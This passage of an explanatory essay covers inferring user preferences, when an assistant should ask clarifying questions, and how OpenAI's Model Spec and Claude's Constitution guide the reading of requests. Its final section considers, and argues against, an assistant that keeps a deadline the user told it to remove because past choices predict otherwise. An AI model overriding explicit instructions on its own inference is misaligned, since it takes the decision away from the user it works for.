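A user who didn't care about deadlines would pick the draft with the deadline in 16 or more of the 20 pairs only about 0.6% of the time. The test also rules out length and format as explanations, provided the edited drafts still read naturally. It doesn't show why the user wants the deadline. One tenant may want the repair done by Friday, while another may want written proof that the landlord ignored a deadline.

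The evaluator should compare those two rival explanations directly. Clifford and colleagues found that different language models can derive principles from the same choices that differ in meaning but reproduce those choices about equally well. An evaluator can therefore ask several models for statements and score them all on the same held-out choices. If two statements each predict 30 of 40 choices but disagree on only four pairs, the other 36 can't help choose between them, so the evaluator should look for new pairs on which they disagree. If the correct statement predicts the user's choice on such pairs 75% of the time, each choice multiplies the odds of the statement that predicted it by three. When four choices out of five favour one statement, the odds are 27 to 1 if the two were equally likely at first. The comparison can't rule out a third explanation that nobody wrote down.

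Finally, the evaluator can show the statement to the person. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a preference model whose dimensions have plain-language labels, so that people can respond to what it has inferred about them. Their feedback sometimes improved its predictions and consistently made people more willing to endorse the result. Only the tenant can explain that Friday mattered because a relative was visiting, and that deadlines usually don't matter to them.

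People also agree with vague or flattering statements, and are often poor at explaining their own choices. A better version of the test shows the tenant four statements, one derived from their choices and three from other users', and asks which fits best. A tenant guessing at random would pick the right one a quarter of the time. If a tenant rejects a statement that has passed every other test, their choices and stated wishes differ. Deciding which of the two is the goal requires a normative assumption, which none of the five tests can supply.

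### When to ask

Often the assistant has to act on a guess before anybody can run these tests. It can compare the expected cost of a wrong guess with the cost of a question. If the assistant gives probability $p$ to its best guess, a wrong guess costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, then a question that settles the matter is worth asking when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose a wrong guess about the landlord email carries a loss of 10 and asking a question carries a loss of 1. After the user has chosen draft Y once, the probability that they want the landlord to act is 0.77, so the expected loss from guessing is $0.23\times10=2.3$ and the assistant should ask. After two such choices, the probability is 0.91 and the expected loss is 0.9, so the assistant should write the email without asking. Guessing and asking have the same expected loss at a probability of 0.90.

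The user's answer may not reveal their real goal, and asking the question adds 1 to the expected loss. If the answer matches the real goal 90% of the time, the remaining expected loss is 1.0 and the total is 2.0, only slightly better than the 2.3 from guessing. If it matches 85% of the time, the total is 2.5 and guessing is better. An answer such as "whatever you think is best" leaves the expected loss from guessing at 2.3, so asking raises the total to 3.3.

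A loss of 10 for a mistake is reasonable if the assistant sends the email itself, but if the user will read the draft first and can put the deadline back, the loss might be only 2. The expected loss at 0.77 is then 0.46, so the assistant should write the draft. There may also be a response that suits both goals. Adding "by Friday" to the 80-word draft makes it two words longer, which a user who wants brevity would hardly notice, and this has a lower expected loss than either guessing or asking.

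These figures hold only if the probabilities are right. An overconfident assistant will ask too rarely, because its estimated probability will pass 0.90 when the correct probability hasn't.

Questions can also reveal wishes that users hadn't thought to mention. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, using an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model asked people what they wanted in content recommendation, moral reasoning and the validation of email addresses. Their answers often revealed more about their preferences than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled. Participants also reported that answering questions took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. The models were far weaker than today's, but the advantage for users doesn't depend much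 on the model, since it is easier to notice an omission when asked about it than to write complete instructions.

Training on ratings may nevertheless teach models not to ask clarifying questions. In HH-RLHF, direct advice had a seven-point advantage over a clarifying question, as the table above shows. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty. A rater choosing between two replies hasn't seen the better answer that a question might lead to, so the question looks unhelpful. To test whether an assistant asks at the right times, an evaluator has to let the conversation continue and rate the final result, with a penalty for each question.

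### How developers tell models to read a request

The developers of the main chatbots publish guidance on how far a model should go beyond the words of a request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The new Spec bases its approach on faithfulness to human intent. It has a new subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

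In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the Spec now discusses at length why models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the plausible readings if it can, and check with the person if they might not endorse the request on reflection. It should use a person's history without generalising too far or overriding the details of the current request. If a user habitually deletes pleasantries, the model would have good reason to leave them out of the landlord email, unless the user asked for a warm tone this time.

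*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic, January 2026) lists five things for Anthropic's model to consider in a request. The table applies them to the landlord email.

| What Claude should consider | In the landlord email |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires, read neither too literally nor too liberally | A shorter version of this email, not a new one |
| Final goals | A working boiler |
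| Background standards that the user might never mention | The deadline stays, and the email still sounds like the user |
| Autonomy | If the user wants the deadline out, Claude may object but should remove it |
| Wellbeing | Someone with no hot water may be under stress |

The constitution says Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and it treats unnecessary questions on simple tasks as a fault. This fits the calculation above, although the constitution gives no numbers.

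The two documents would probably lead to the same email, but their general approaches differ more. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, while Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, whereas in the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's models should raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in hard cases. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

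### Can an inferred goal override what people said?

A system that treats a requester's words as one piece of evidence among many can end up ignoring them. The tenant may type "leave out the deadline", and the assistant may keep it because the tenant's past choices suggest they want deadlines. But people change their minds, make exceptions, and may have reasons they don't care to explain. An assistant that holds them to their past behaviour takes a decision away from them, even if its predictions are usually accurate.

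One reply is that nobody can follow an instruction without inference. Read literally, "make this email shorter" would allow an assistant to delete everything except the greeting. The assistant has to infer what the instruction leaves open, and a good inference also gives great weight to what the instruction states explicitly. Suppose a user who wants brevity would type "leave out the deadline" half the time, and one who wants the landlord to act would type it 2% of the time, perhaps by mistake. The instruction then multiplies the odds in favour of brevity by 25. If the user has already chosen draft Y twice, the instruction lowers the probability that they want the landlord to act from 0.91 to 0.30.

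But this reply fails once the assistant has enough history. After six independent choices of Y, the odds that the user wants the landlord to act are about 1,200 to 1. The same instruction lowers them only to about 49 to 1, so an assistant that relied on Bayes' rule alone would keep the deadline. Given its assumptions, the calculation is right about what is probable, but it leaves out the user's right to decide.

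OpenAI's Spec deals with this by adding a rule that a model must not treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The model may still point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's. OpenAI had given a related reason in March 2026 for having models follow a chain of instructions. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for everybody.

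Under this rule, the assistant follows explicit instructions on the points they cover, within the developer's safety limits, and infers what the user wants on everything else. This is hard when it is unclear whether the user meant an instruction to cover a point, as with "shorter" and the deadline. The assistant can keep the deadline and add one line under the draft, "I kept the Friday deadline; tell me if you'd rather leave it out". The user can read this in a second and decide.
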